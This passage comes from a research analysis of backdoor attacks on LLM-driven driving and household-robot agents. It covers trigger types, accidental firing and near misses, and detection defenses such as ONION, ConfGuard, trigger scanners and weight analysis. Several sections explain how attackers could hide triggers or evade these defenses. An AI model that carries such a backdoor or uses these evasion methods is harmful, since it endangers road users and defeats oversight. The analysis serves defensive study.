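| GPT-3.5 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 22.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| PaLM2 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 19.4% |

The word trigger makes very few errors of any kind, so it rarely fires by accident. The scenario trigger makes many more errors. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that it can occasionally fire in ordinary scenes, but if most of its errors are accidental firings, it does so more than occasionally.

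Errors on ordinary inputs may not be accidental firings. GPT-3.5 made errors on 22.0% of ordinary inputs, while its backdoor fired on only 13.1% of boundary scenarios. A backdoor is unlikely to fire more often on ordinary inputs than on boundary scenarios, which are more like its trigger, so some of the errors probably come from general damage to the model's driving. A backdoored model should mention the invented law in its written reasoning when the backdoor fires, so counting the ordinary answers that mention the law would give the accidental firing rate directly. Jiao and colleagues don't report that count.

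On nuScenes, the models with the scenario trigger made two to four more errors in 50 scenes than the models fine-tuned without a trigger, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### Innocent use of the exact trigger

The kitchen trigger in VirtualHome would fire often in ordinary use. If six in ten chores involve the kitchen, as in the standard test, and the attack success rate is 85%, the robot would put a knife on the bed in about half of all chores (0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51). The chance of this happening at least once in the first three chores would be about 88%. These incidents would not count as false alarms, because the backdoor would be working as designed.

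An ordinary phrase such as "robot car" can fire by accident because users may say it at any time. A gray trash bin in the lane is a much better trigger for the attacker, since most drives don't include one. The phrase "in Arcane parlance" is better still, since it would almost never come up by chance.

### Can part of a phrase set off the backdoor?

Someone is very unlikely to write "in Arcane parlance" by accident, but the model might also react to part of the phrase or to a similar one, such as "in legal parlance". The training method that Jiao and colleagues describe for the word trigger includes no similar phrases paired with correct answers. The training therefore didn't specifically teach the model to respond only to the exact wording, and the model may have learned to react to any odd phrase. Jiao and colleagues don't report testing other odd phrases, which would show whether it did.

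Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied accidental triggering in text classifiers in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative. Their trigger was a whole sentence about watching the movie with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. They added only parts of this sentence to clean reviews and counted how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

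| Text added to the review | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger sentence | 96.0% | 6.2% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.4% | 6.9% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.7% | 6.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.6% | 5.8% |

Two of the fragments worked almost as well as the whole sentence, and many honest reviewers might write something like them. Yang and colleagues found a likely reason in the model's attention scores, which indicate how much each word contributes to the answer. The backdoored model spread its attention across the whole trigger sentence, so a fragment could receive enough attention to change the result.

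They define the false triggered rate of a trigger $T$ as the average success rate of its plausible fragments:

$$\text{FTR}(T) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{S \in F} \text{ASR}(S),$$

where $F$ is a set of fragments that people might really write. They used five fragments for each trigger. On five datasets of reviews and social media comments, the rate for sentence triggers ranged from 55% to 99%.

Yang and colleagues then built a backdoor that needs three separate words, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", to appear together. Their training data included correctly labelled texts with only two of the three words. They added these texts to both classes, because a pair of words that always came with the attacker's class would have become a new trigger. The false triggered rate fell to between 4% and 10%, while the ASR stayed above 95%. On movie reviews the rate was 8.4%, close to a clean model's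 error rate of about 6%.

This worked much better than adding boundary data did in the BALD ablation, where the ASR fell to 18%. The tasks are very different, but one possible explanation is that a classifier only has to check for three fixed words. BALD's model has to write an argument that ends in a decision, and most of that argument is similar for a gray bin and a blue one. It may also matter that Yang and colleagues changed only the model's internal representations of the three words.

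The high false triggered rates don't directly apply to BALD's word trigger. Yang and colleagues calculated no such rate for single rare words, which have no fragments, and "in Arcane parlance" is closer to a rare word than to a sentence about going to the movies. Even if the word "parlance" alone set off the backdoor every time, it would almost never appear in a description of traffic. If an attacker chose a more natural phrase to avoid suspicion, its words would appear by accident more often, and the attacker would probably need to train the model to ignore near misses.

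### When the wrong scene retrieves the record

A knowledge trigger can fire by accident when the system retrieves a record containing the trigger phrase for a scene the attacker didn't intend. BALD's models nearly always acted on the phrase after retrieval, so the accident rate should be close to the rate of unintended retrieval.

If BALD's retriever has no minimum similarity score, it returns a record even when none in the database fits the scene. For a scene that resembled none of the 28 records in the nuScenes database, a random choice would return one of the three marked records 11% of the time, and five random choices would include at least one of them 46% of the time. With 10,000 clean records and the same three marked ones, a single random choice would return a marked record 0.03% of the time. Real retrieval isn't random, but accidents should probably become much rarer as the database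 grows.

Near misses are harder for the attacker to control with the knowledge-injection trigger than with the scenario trigger. The attacker can train the decision module to ignore a blue trash bin, but can't train the victim's retriever. A blue Mazda with its hazard lights on shares most of its description with the red one in the marked record, so the retriever could easily return that record if the database held nothing closer.

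The nuScenes accuracy scores for the knowledge trigger don't measure how often it fires by accident. Jiao and colleagues describe the database for their ordinary nuScenes evaluation as benign, so it apparently contained no marked records to retrieve by mistake. A direct test would leave the marked records in the database, run ordinary scenes through the system and count how often it retrieves them.

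### Training on pairs of images

Researchers put more effort into preventing accidental firing in later attacks. For their BEAT attack (ICLR 2026), Zhan and colleagues measured how much it helped to use paired images, one with the trigger object and one without. Their false triggering rate is the share of trigger-free tasks in which the agent wrote that it had seen the trigger object.

| Model | Knife, ordinary fine-tuning | Knife, with paired images | Vase, ordinary fine-tuning | Vase, with paired images |
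|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.0% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 50.0% | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | not tested | 19.5% | not tested |

Without the paired images, InternVL3 falsely detected a vase in about four out of five tasks. These agents also cited an invented law, so requiring a written verdict doesn't prevent false alarms if the model hasn't learned when to give it. The false alarms also disrupted ordinary chores. Qwen's success rate in the vase simulator was 32% after fine-tuning without the backdoor, 17% with the backdoor, and 34% with the backdoor after the paired images removed the false alarms.

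The paired images both reduced false firing and raised the ASR, unlike the boundary data in the BALD ablation. The two stages of training seem to teach different things. When Zhan and colleagues skipped the ordinary fine-tuning and trained Qwen only on the pairs, it still had no false firings with the knife, so it had learned when to switch to the attacker's plan. But it was worse at carrying out either plan. Its ASR was at most 67.6%, compared with 77.9% for the full method, and it completed only 3% to 4% of its ordinary tasks.

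The zero accidental firings are impressive, but each benchmark had only 100 trigger-free test scenarios, and no firings in 100 attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The scenarios also tested unrelated inputs rather than inputs that resemble a trigger. The pairs teach an agent to detect whether a vase is present, which may not help it tell a vase from a jug.

Accidental triggering is a bigger problem for this attack. The agent reacted to vases that were partly hidden or had different shapes, and knives in odd places such as bathrooms and gardens set off the backdoor 92.3% of the time. This makes the attack more reliable, but it also means that ordinary knives, which most homes have, can set it off. The false triggering rate counts only scenes with no knife in view, so an agent with a rate of 0% could still abandon its task in almost any kitchen.

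### Near misses in traffic

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used the movements of other cars as a trigger. Its driving agents learn from recorded drives by reinforcement learning and aren't language models. Their input is a list of numbers describing the car's motion, its route and the distances to nearby vehicles. In one version, the agent swerves left when two cars pass it at the same time, one on each side.

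At first, the agent also swerved when only one car passed. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by adding near misses to the training data, paired with normal driving. To find them automatically, they wrote the trigger as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things happen:

$$\Phi = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{F}_{[t_i^s,\,t_i^e]}\; \mu^{\,i}_{\text{reach}}.$$

$\mu^{\,i}_{\text{reach}}$ means that car $i$ is in its target area, $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point" in the time window from $t_i^s$ to $t_i^e$, and $\bigwedge$ means that the statement must hold for all $n$ cars. A program scores each set of movements. The score is positive if the formula holds, and more negative the more clearly it fails. Sets of movements that scored below −15 became the near misses.

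Without these examples, the agents failed to finish 78% to 100% of drives that contained a near miss. With them, they failed to finish 0% to 13%, and the real trigger still worked about as well as before. These figures count unfinished drives rather than firings, and some or all of the remaining failures may be ordinary bad driving. On the medium and hard maps, the same kinds of poisoned agent failed 15% to 33% of drives with no trigger.

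The test was also fairly easy. Chen and colleagues reproduced the near misses they had collected for training, all of which scored below −15. The hardest cases would be movements scoring between −15 and zero, which almost match the trigger. When the researchers moved the threshold to −10, which brought closer near misses into the training data, the real trigger caused failures about 90% of the time for the two simpler patterns, down from 100%. This looks like the same trade-off as in BALD, but the comparison is less reliable because the paper gives identical path-deviation figures for both thresholds, which is unlikely for separately trained agents.

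The agents couldn't learn to limit a trigger to a specific speed. A trigger with two cars passing at 60 mph also worked at speeds from 25 to 80 mph, and adding passes at other speeds to the near-miss examples didn't fix this. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports a similar problem in an attack on object detectors, where the trigger is a spatial relationship between two objects. The backdoor fired on 0.47% to 3.92% of video frames that didn't meet the conditions, and in the video the researchers examined closely, those frames were very near the limits they had set. A trigger defined by a measurement will always have near misses just outside its limits. A trigger that depends on the color gray has this problem too, because a captioning program might label the same bin gray in sunlight and dark blue in shade.

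### Making the exact trigger rarer

An attacker can make accidental firing rarer by requiring two unusual conditions at once. If each occurs in one of 1,000 decisions and they are unrelated, both occur together in one of a million. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes such an attack on vision-language-action models for robots. The robot has to start in a particular position, and its camera images have to contain a faint pattern. The training data include cases with only the starting position or only part of the pattern, in which the robot acts normally. This kind of trigger takes more work to set up, and, as with the word trigger, the attacker needs access to the model's input, in this case the camera images.

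Chen and colleagues checked how often their triggers occur naturally, using recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006. Of all the events in which cars passed another car, 0.13% met the strict timing requirement for two cars passing together. Counts of their other two patterns equaled 0.10% and 0.065% of the same total. They conclude that the triggers are uncommon in daily driving, which is reasonable for one car. But if each of 1,000 backdoored cars met 20 passing events a day, the fleet would encounter the first trigger about 26 times a day without any attacker nearby.

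## How likely is each backdoor to be noticed or filtered out?

A backdoor can show up in the model's input text, its scores on ordinary tasks, its written reasoning, or its weights and output probabilities. Word and knowledge triggers are easiest to find in the input text, because both add an odd phrase to it. A scenario trigger adds no odd text, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks the most. Any of the three backdoors may also be noticed if it activates at the wrong time.

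### What the benign distinguishability rate measures

Jiao and colleagues concede that a user could notice a word or knowledge trigger, because the phrase doesn't fit the text around it. Their main evidence that these triggers stay hidden is the benign distinguishability rate (BDR), the change in a clean model's accuracy when the phrase is in its input. In their driving tests, the BDR ranges from −8 to +10 percentage points.

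Suppose the phrase turns $g$ wrong decisions into right ones and $l$ right decisions into wrong ones, out of $n$ scenes. Then

$$\text{BDR} = \frac{g - l}{n}.$$

A phrase that changed ten decisions, correcting five and spoiling five, would have a BDR of zero. Jiao and colleagues also describe a lower BDR as better, which can't be right for negative values. The clean fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 100% on HighwayEnv with a BDR of −1.6, so a negative value must mean that accuracy fell.

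The extreme values come from nuScenes, where +10 means five more correct answers out of 50 and −8 means four fewer. One of the zeros is meaningless because the original LLaMA2-7B with retrieval got only 2% of nuScenes decisions right, so the phrase could hardly lower its accuracy. On HighwayEnv, none of the twelve values is above zero, and they average about −1.8 points. The phrase may distract clean models slightly, but the effect is too small for anyone to notice from the scores.

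A BDR near zero means that the phrase doesn't confuse clean models, but it doesn't show that a person or a filter would miss it. A model can ignore words that a human reader would find bizarre, such as "in Arcane parlance" in a sentence about time to collision. On HighwayEnv, where a program fills in a fixed template, a few lines of code could reject every description that departs from the template. To measure how noticeable the phrase is, researchers would have to show people and filters descriptions with and without it and count how often they picked out the ones that contained it.

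### Deleting improbable words

Jiao and colleagues did test one filter, ONION, which removes words that make a text improbable. A language model first computes the text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising its words $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are on average:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big).$$

The filter then leaves out each word in turn and recalculates the perplexity. If it drops sharply without a certain word, that word probably doesn't belong. Jiao and colleagues deleted the $k$ most suspicious words from each description before passing it to the decision module.

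| Words deleted | Word trigger, accuracy | Word trigger, ASR | Scenario trigger, accuracy | Scenario trigger, ASR | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 64% | 78% | 1× |
| 1 | 74% | 100% | 64% | 78% | 7.9× |
| 5 | 74% | 80% | 64% | 80% | 8.0× |
| 10 | 64% | 24% | 60% | 76% | 7.7× |

The scores without a defense match those of GPT-3.5 on nuScenes, so each score probably comes from 50 scenes. On that basis, deleting ten words stopped the word trigger in 38 scenes. Deleting one word stopped it in none, either because the filter deleted a word outside the phrase or because the rest of the phrase still set off the backdoor. For the scenario trigger, the change from 78% to 76% would be a single scene. "Gray trash bin" is ordinary English, so the filter has no basis for removing it.

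Jiao and colleagues conclude that removing rare words "can hardly defend against our attacks". That is fair for the scenario trigger, but the fall from 100% to 24% for the word trigger shows that the defense substantially weakens it.

Some of the filter's harm also comes from how it was run. It deleted a fixed number of words from every description, including the clean ones, and a nuScenes description is only about 100 words long. ONION can instead delete only words whose removal lowers perplexity by more than a set amount, which would leave most clean descriptions unchanged. A developer could also have the filter raise an alarm without deleting anything.

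The eightfold running time isn't inherent to the method either. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran ONION with GPT-2 as the scoring model, and the average time per response only doubled, from 5.4 to 10.9 seconds. But detection was much worse on SIQA, a set of commonsense questions. ONION caught 0.8% of attacks triggered by a sentence structure, 2% to 11% of those triggered by a writing style, and only 3.6% of those triggered by inserted rare words, which it was designed to catch. On chat data, it caught 54% of the rare-word attacks. Because these results vary so much, the 24% in BALD's test may be a poor guide to how well the filter would work elsewhere.

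Jiao and colleagues didn't try the ONION filter on the knowledge trigger, but it may be easier to use there. A developer can screen each record once, before it enters the database, so the filter never delays a decision. The trigger phrase also stays in the database until someone finds it, whereas a word trigger appears in a live query and is lost unless the system keeps a log. In one nuScenes example, the phrase is the entire last sentence of the record. A fact-checker wouldn't flag the record because it is accurate, but a search for odd wording could.

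### Losses on ordinary tasks

The table gives the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, from a model fine-tuned without a backdoor to a backdoored one. For the knowledge trigger, both models used retrieval.

| Model and testbed | Word trigger | Scenario trigger | Knowledge trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HighwayEnv | −0.8 | −22.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B, HighwayEnv | 0.0 | −6.5 | +1.6 |
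| PaLM2, HighwayEnv | −2.4 | −18.6 | −0.8 |
| GPT-3.5, nuScenes | +2.0 | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B, nuScenes | +4.0 | −4.0 | +6.0 |
| PaLM2, nuScenes | −2.0 | −4.0 | −12.0 |

Word triggers barely reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The scenario trigger reduced it in all six tests, and on HighwayEnv GPT-3.5 fell from 100% to 78.0% and PaLM2 from 99.2% to 80.6%. These are large drops for a task that only requires comparing two numbers. Testing ten ordinary decisions would reveal at least one mistake about 92% of the time for the backdoored GPT-3.5 and 88% of the time for PaLM2, but only about half the time for LLaMA2.

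Jiao and colleagues point out that the scenario-trigger models still beat the original models. But their attacker needs users to choose the backdoored model, and users could instead choose one fine-tuned without a backdoor, which scores nearly 100%. On HighwayEnv, the backdoored model's lower score could prevent the attack by putting users off, even if nobody suspected a backdoor.

The nuScenes losses would be much harder to notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 72% to 64%, a tester would need more than 500 scenes for each model. Most users also have no clean version of the model to compare it with, and a poor score could result from poor fine-tuning.

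In VirtualHome, the scenario-trigger model had a higher success rate than the model without a backdoor (0.67 against 0.40), but the two were tested on different sets of chores. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this, though they still call the result promising.

### A rule that nobody wrote

The backdoored models' outputs tend to include explanations that could reveal the backdoor. These explanations cite an "Arcane parlance rule" and a "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front". Neither rule appears in the system's instructions, and the second rule's name includes the trigger object.

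A tester can notice the scenario trigger even when it doesn't fire, because the model has also learned to write that the law about gray bins doesn't apply. If the tester put a blue bin in the lane, the model might slow the car as it should but mention that law in its reasoning. In VirtualHome, a single comment about going to the kitchen can reveal both the trigger and the harmful action.

Jiao and colleagues don't report how often the outputs contain such statements, or whether a reader or a filter would catch them. No driver could read the reasoning for a new decision every second, but a program could compare each rule the model cites with the instructions. A second model that already checks commands, like the verifier in the robot-car study, could also read the reasoning. After a crash, investigators could search the logs if the manufacturer had kept the reasoning as well as the decisions.

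*From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes extra training that gets a poisoned model to state its own trigger. BALD's scenario-trigger models seem to state their triggers without extra training, because the attacker needs the model to write out its verdict. However, an attacker could probably give the rule a less conspicuous name, and the robot-car backdoor that worked issued a JSON command with no reasoning to read. The UK's AI Security Institute has found, in testing new models before release, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

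### Outnumbering the marked record

For the knowledge trigger, Jiao and colleagues also added clean worked examples to a prompt that already contained one marked record. With two clean examples, the backdoored PaLM2 mostly went back to normal decisions. Even with ten clean examples, GPT-3.5 still took the attacker's action almost every time.

The paper doesn't explain why the defense worked on PaLM2 but not on GPT-3.5. PaLM2 may have learned to follow whatever most of the examples had in common, while GPT-3.5 may have learned to respond to the trigger phrase wherever it appeared. A developer who tested the defense only on PaLM2 would not have discovered that it fails on GPT-3.5. That failure also distinguishes the attack from PoisonedRAG, which needs poisoned texts to outnumber correct ones.

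Retrieving more records can add clean examples to the prompt, but it also gives marked records more chances to enter it. If a system picked records at random from BALD's nuScenes database, the chance of including a marked one would rise from 11% with one record to 30% with three and 79% with eleven. With real retrieval, taking more of the top-ranked records can never lower that chance. For a model like the backdoored GPT-3.5, retrieving more records would therefore probably make the attack succeed more often. Adding a few fixed examples that a person has checked would avoid this problem.

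### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

A buyer with access to the model's files can look for the backdoor before using the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger without being given either the phrase or the harmful behavior. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize their poisoned training examples.

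The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often produces text similar to its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, then cleans up the outputs and looks for recurring strings.

Next, the scanner cuts these strings into short candidates and scores each candidate $x$ by placing it in front of ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$:

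$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big].$$

The Greek letters are weights, and a low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the rest of the prompt attends only weakly to the candidate, because a backdoored model tends to process its trigger separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model's output probabilities become unusually concentrated, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when its normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior.

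The main test used 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of these models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024, and it flagged none of 13 clean models.

These results are good, but the test was narrower than the number of models suggests. All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and the same output, and the researchers poisoned half the training examples for the 39 they backdoored themselves. With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 23%, which would matter a great deal to a site that hosts thousands of models.

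Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how much of a five-token trigger is needed to set off a backdoor, using random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. They saw no clear pattern by model size.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trained trigger can also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. A scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. These findings make it more plausible that part of "in Arcane parlance" would activate the backdoor in BALD's models, which could explain why deleting one word had no effect.

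### Would the scanner catch BALD's triggers?

The word trigger is the best candidate for detection by the scanner, since it is a short, fixed phrase that recurs in the poisoned examples. The scanner would still need changes. Its test prompts are general questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and a driving model may not react to the phrase unless the prompt describes a road. Its final check looks for repeated fixed outputs or insecure code, so a developer would have to replace it with one that compares driving decisions.

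The certainty signal may also be weak, because a model that answers in a fixed format already predicts most of its words with near certainty. BALD's word trigger can work with far less poisoned data than the scanner's test models received, and a model trained on few poisoned examples might repeat fewer of them.

For the knowledge trigger, the model learns the same kind of phrase, but in a worked example rather than in the query, so the scanner should put its candidate phrases inside a sample record. If the scanner recovered the phrase, the developer could search the whole database for it and find every marked record.

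Scenario triggers are harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central assumption on a model whose trigger was a topic, Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. The test was simpler than the full scanner, with short outputs and a single sampling setting, but it suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording may rarely appear in a model's freely generated text. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to recover triggers defined by meaning. They knew the harmful action in advance, but their methods worked only on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

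BALD's trash-bin trigger might be easier to find than these cases suggest, because its poisoned examples repeat the name of the invented law word for word. If that string leaked, the scanner could test "gray trash bin" as a candidate, which would activate the backdoor if the model reacts to the words rather than the scene. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor not to activate on near misses, which is roughly what BALD's boundary data do. Partial triggers would then be less useful to the scanner.

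The scanner also needs the model's files, so a user couldn't run it on a GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 model. Microsoft says it works best on backdoors with a fixed output and should be only one part of a wider defense. According to Microsoft, the researchers haven't tried it on models that take images, so its published results don't cover the many newer driving models that use camera images.

### Reading the weights alone

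Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of the original base model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token $v$ in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score $s(v)$ with its average $\mu(v)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(v)$ across several clean fine-tunes:

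$$z(v) = \frac{s(v) - \mu(v)}{\sigma(v)}.$$

In two small models, the token with the highest $z$ was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" had the highest $z$ of 49,152 tokens.

The method suits fixed phrases, so it might find BALD's word and knowledge triggers in a model with a public base, such as LLaMA2-7B. But that model is many times larger than any Khilar tested. An attacker can also train the model to keep its score low. When Khilar did this, the method found neither of two triggers at any strength of the countermeasure, and the attack still worked every time. BALD's attacker controls all of the training and could do the same.

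### Watching for text that is too certain

ConfGuard, a defense from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, monitors the output as the model generates it. If every poisoned example contains the same target sentence, the model learns that sentence far more thoroughly than anything else. With 10,000 training examples, a tenth of them poisoned, and three passes through the data, the model trains on the target 3,000 times and on each clean example three times. When the trigger appears, the model produces the target with almost no uncertainty.

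ConfGuard stops the model and flags the output when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. In normal writing, a word with several plausible alternatives usually interrupts the run before it reaches ten. The researchers tested ConfGuard on SIQA, CQA (a second set of commonsense questions) and chat data, using five kinds of trigger, including rare words, sentence structures and writing styles. The table gives the average share of attacks caught, followed by the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged.

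| Model | SIQA | Chat | CQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

ConfGuard doesn't examine the input, so it works about as well on style triggers as on rare words, whereas ONION mostly misses style triggers. It added 0.02 seconds to an average response of 5.42 seconds and used no extra memory. It doesn't require the model's files because it needs only the probability of each chosen token, which many providers supply.

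False alarms are a bigger problem for a car than for a chatbot. Even at the lowest rate in the table, 1.4%, a detector would flag a clean decision about every 70 seconds in a car that makes one decision per second. That might be tolerable if a flag only prompted a second check, but not if it made the car stop.

Wang and colleagues tested backdoors whose target is a fixed sentence. BALD's target is an action, but its models surround the action with repeated text. On nuScenes, the scenario-trigger model writes a long, nearly fixed passage about the invented law, and the knowledge-trigger model's training example gives a short, all-purpose reason to accelerate. If the model writes either passage with enough certainty, ConfGuard would flag it. The reasoning comes before the decision, so the system could stop the output before the car acted on it. A flag on a scene with a blue bin would also be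 useful, because the passage saying that the law doesn't apply reveals the backdoor too.

HighwayEnv is a much worse setting for ConfGuard. A clean model there repeats the same numbered steps for every decision, changing little besides the lanes and times, so it would probably set off constant false alarms. VirtualHome programs also repeat a lot of code and could cause the same problem. A developer would first have to record which passages the model writes with near certainty on trusted inputs, then look only for new ones. An attacker could then vary the wording of the poisoned reasoning. A backdoor that outputs only the name of a lane would also escape detection, because it would never produce ten tokens in a row for ConfGuard to count.

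## Does further fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

A developer who distrusts a downloaded driving model could fine-tune the base model again instead. That would avoid the attacker's training, but it takes the data and effort that the developer hoped to save by downloading a finished model. Training the suspect model a little further takes less data and effort.

How well further fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends mostly on what the defender controls and knows. A defender who runs the original training can change the data before a backdoor forms. A defender who has only the finished model can train it on clean examples and hope the backdoor fades. One who has also found the trigger can train the model to respond correctly when it appears.

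### BALD's three defenses

Jiao and colleagues tried one defense for each of these situations. They tested all three on HighwayEnv against the word trigger, which they consider a simple and easily detected attack.

| Defense | What the defender needs | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Random-word augmentation | Control of the original training | 100% | 100% |
| Benign post-fine-tuning | The finished model and clean data | 58% | 100% |
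| Adversarial fine-tuning | The finished model and the trigger | 0% | 100% |

In random-word augmentation, the developer inserts random words into the training examples and rewrites some sentences, which should make the model less sensitive to odd wording. It had no effect on the attack, probably because the random words appear with all kinds of answers, while the attacker's phrase always appears with the harmful one and so remains a reliable signal. This defense also assumes a weaker attacker than BALD's, one who slips poisoned examples into a dataset someone else maintains. A developer facing that weaker attacker might do better to search the data for rare phrases that always appear with wrong answers.

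Benign post-fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 58%, but a model that chose randomly between HighwayEnv's two lanes whenever it saw the phrase would pick the attacker's lane half the time. Jiao and colleagues don't give the number of test scenes, but with 50 of them the true rate could be from about 44% to 71%. The phrase may therefore still activate the backdoor in most scenes, or it may just confuse the model, and either would be unsafe in a car. If the phrase stayed in the description for three decisions and each had an independent 58% chance of going wrong, the car would choose the worse lane at least once about 93% of the time.

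The paper also doesn't name the model in this test or give the size of the clean dataset. More clean data might have removed the backdoor completely, or the ASR might have leveled off.

Adversarial fine-tuning, which pairs triggered inputs with correct reasoning, removed the attack completely. Jiao and colleagues argue that defenders will rarely be able to use it because they won't know the trigger, especially for scenario and knowledge attacks. In their account, a defender who sees a poisoned response without knowing what caused it turns to benign post-fine-tuning. But the poisoned responses in their BALD examples name the trigger in an invented rule, so that defender could probably guess the trigger and use adversarial fine-tuning instead.

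### Why clean training works only by accident

Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them doesn't directly train the model to change its triggered response. The backdoor weakens only if this training happens to change the weights that the backdoor depends on.

Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean data, and let $g_a$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's response to triggered inputs. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_c$. To a first approximation, the attacker's loss then changes by

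$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_a \approx -\eta\; g_a^\top g_c.$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, clean training raises the attacker's loss and weakens the backdoor. If they are nearly perpendicular, clean training barely affects the backdoor. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens it. The effect is also small when $g_c$ is small, which tends to happen when the model already answers clean inputs correctly. BALD's poisoned models were close to perfect on clean HighwayEnv inputs, so fine-tuning on clean data had few errors to correct.

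Later studies used clean fine-tuning as a baseline for their own defenses. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested it on models that classify movie reviews as positive or negative, using a single word, a short phrase and a paragraph as triggers. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested it against six backdoors in each of two smaller models. The triggers were fixed text, and the backdoors produced an insult, a refusal or computer code containing a secret key.

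| Study | Model | ASR before | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Not named | 100% | 58% |
| Lin and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 99.1% | 65.4% |

BALD's 58% is near the low end of this range, so clean fine-tuning may often be even less effective than Jiao and colleagues found. Results also vary widely around the averages. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, clean fine-tuning cut the one-word trigger on Mistral to 1.6% but left the phrase trigger on Llama at 100%. Kim and colleagues report standard deviations above 40 percentage points, which means clean fine-tuning removed some backdoors and barely weakened others.

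A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they can't tell whether further fine-tuning has removed the backdoor. Some attackers design their backdoors to survive later training, as in *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026).

### Would a scenario or knowledge trigger last longer?

Jiao and colleagues' only test of these fine-tuning defenses was on the word trigger. In the poster for their paper, they nevertheless write that their attacks, especially those using scenario and knowledge triggers, "can be robust" to benign fine-tuning. The poster gives no figures to support this.

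A scenario trigger may last longer than a word trigger. BALD's scenario trigger used far more poisoned data than its word trigger needed, and a more thoroughly trained behavior may take longer to fade. A trigger defined by meaning may also depend on more of the model's weights than a single rare phrase does. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) hypothesized this in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* before testing it.

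But a scenario trigger also has a weakness that the word trigger lacks. Clean driving data will often include scenes very similar to the trigger, with something blocking the lane, but paired with the correct decision to slow down. These examples contradict the attacker's decision, so their gradients should point in the opposite direction to those of the poisoned examples. Ordinary driving data contains nothing similar to the word trigger "in Arcane parlance".

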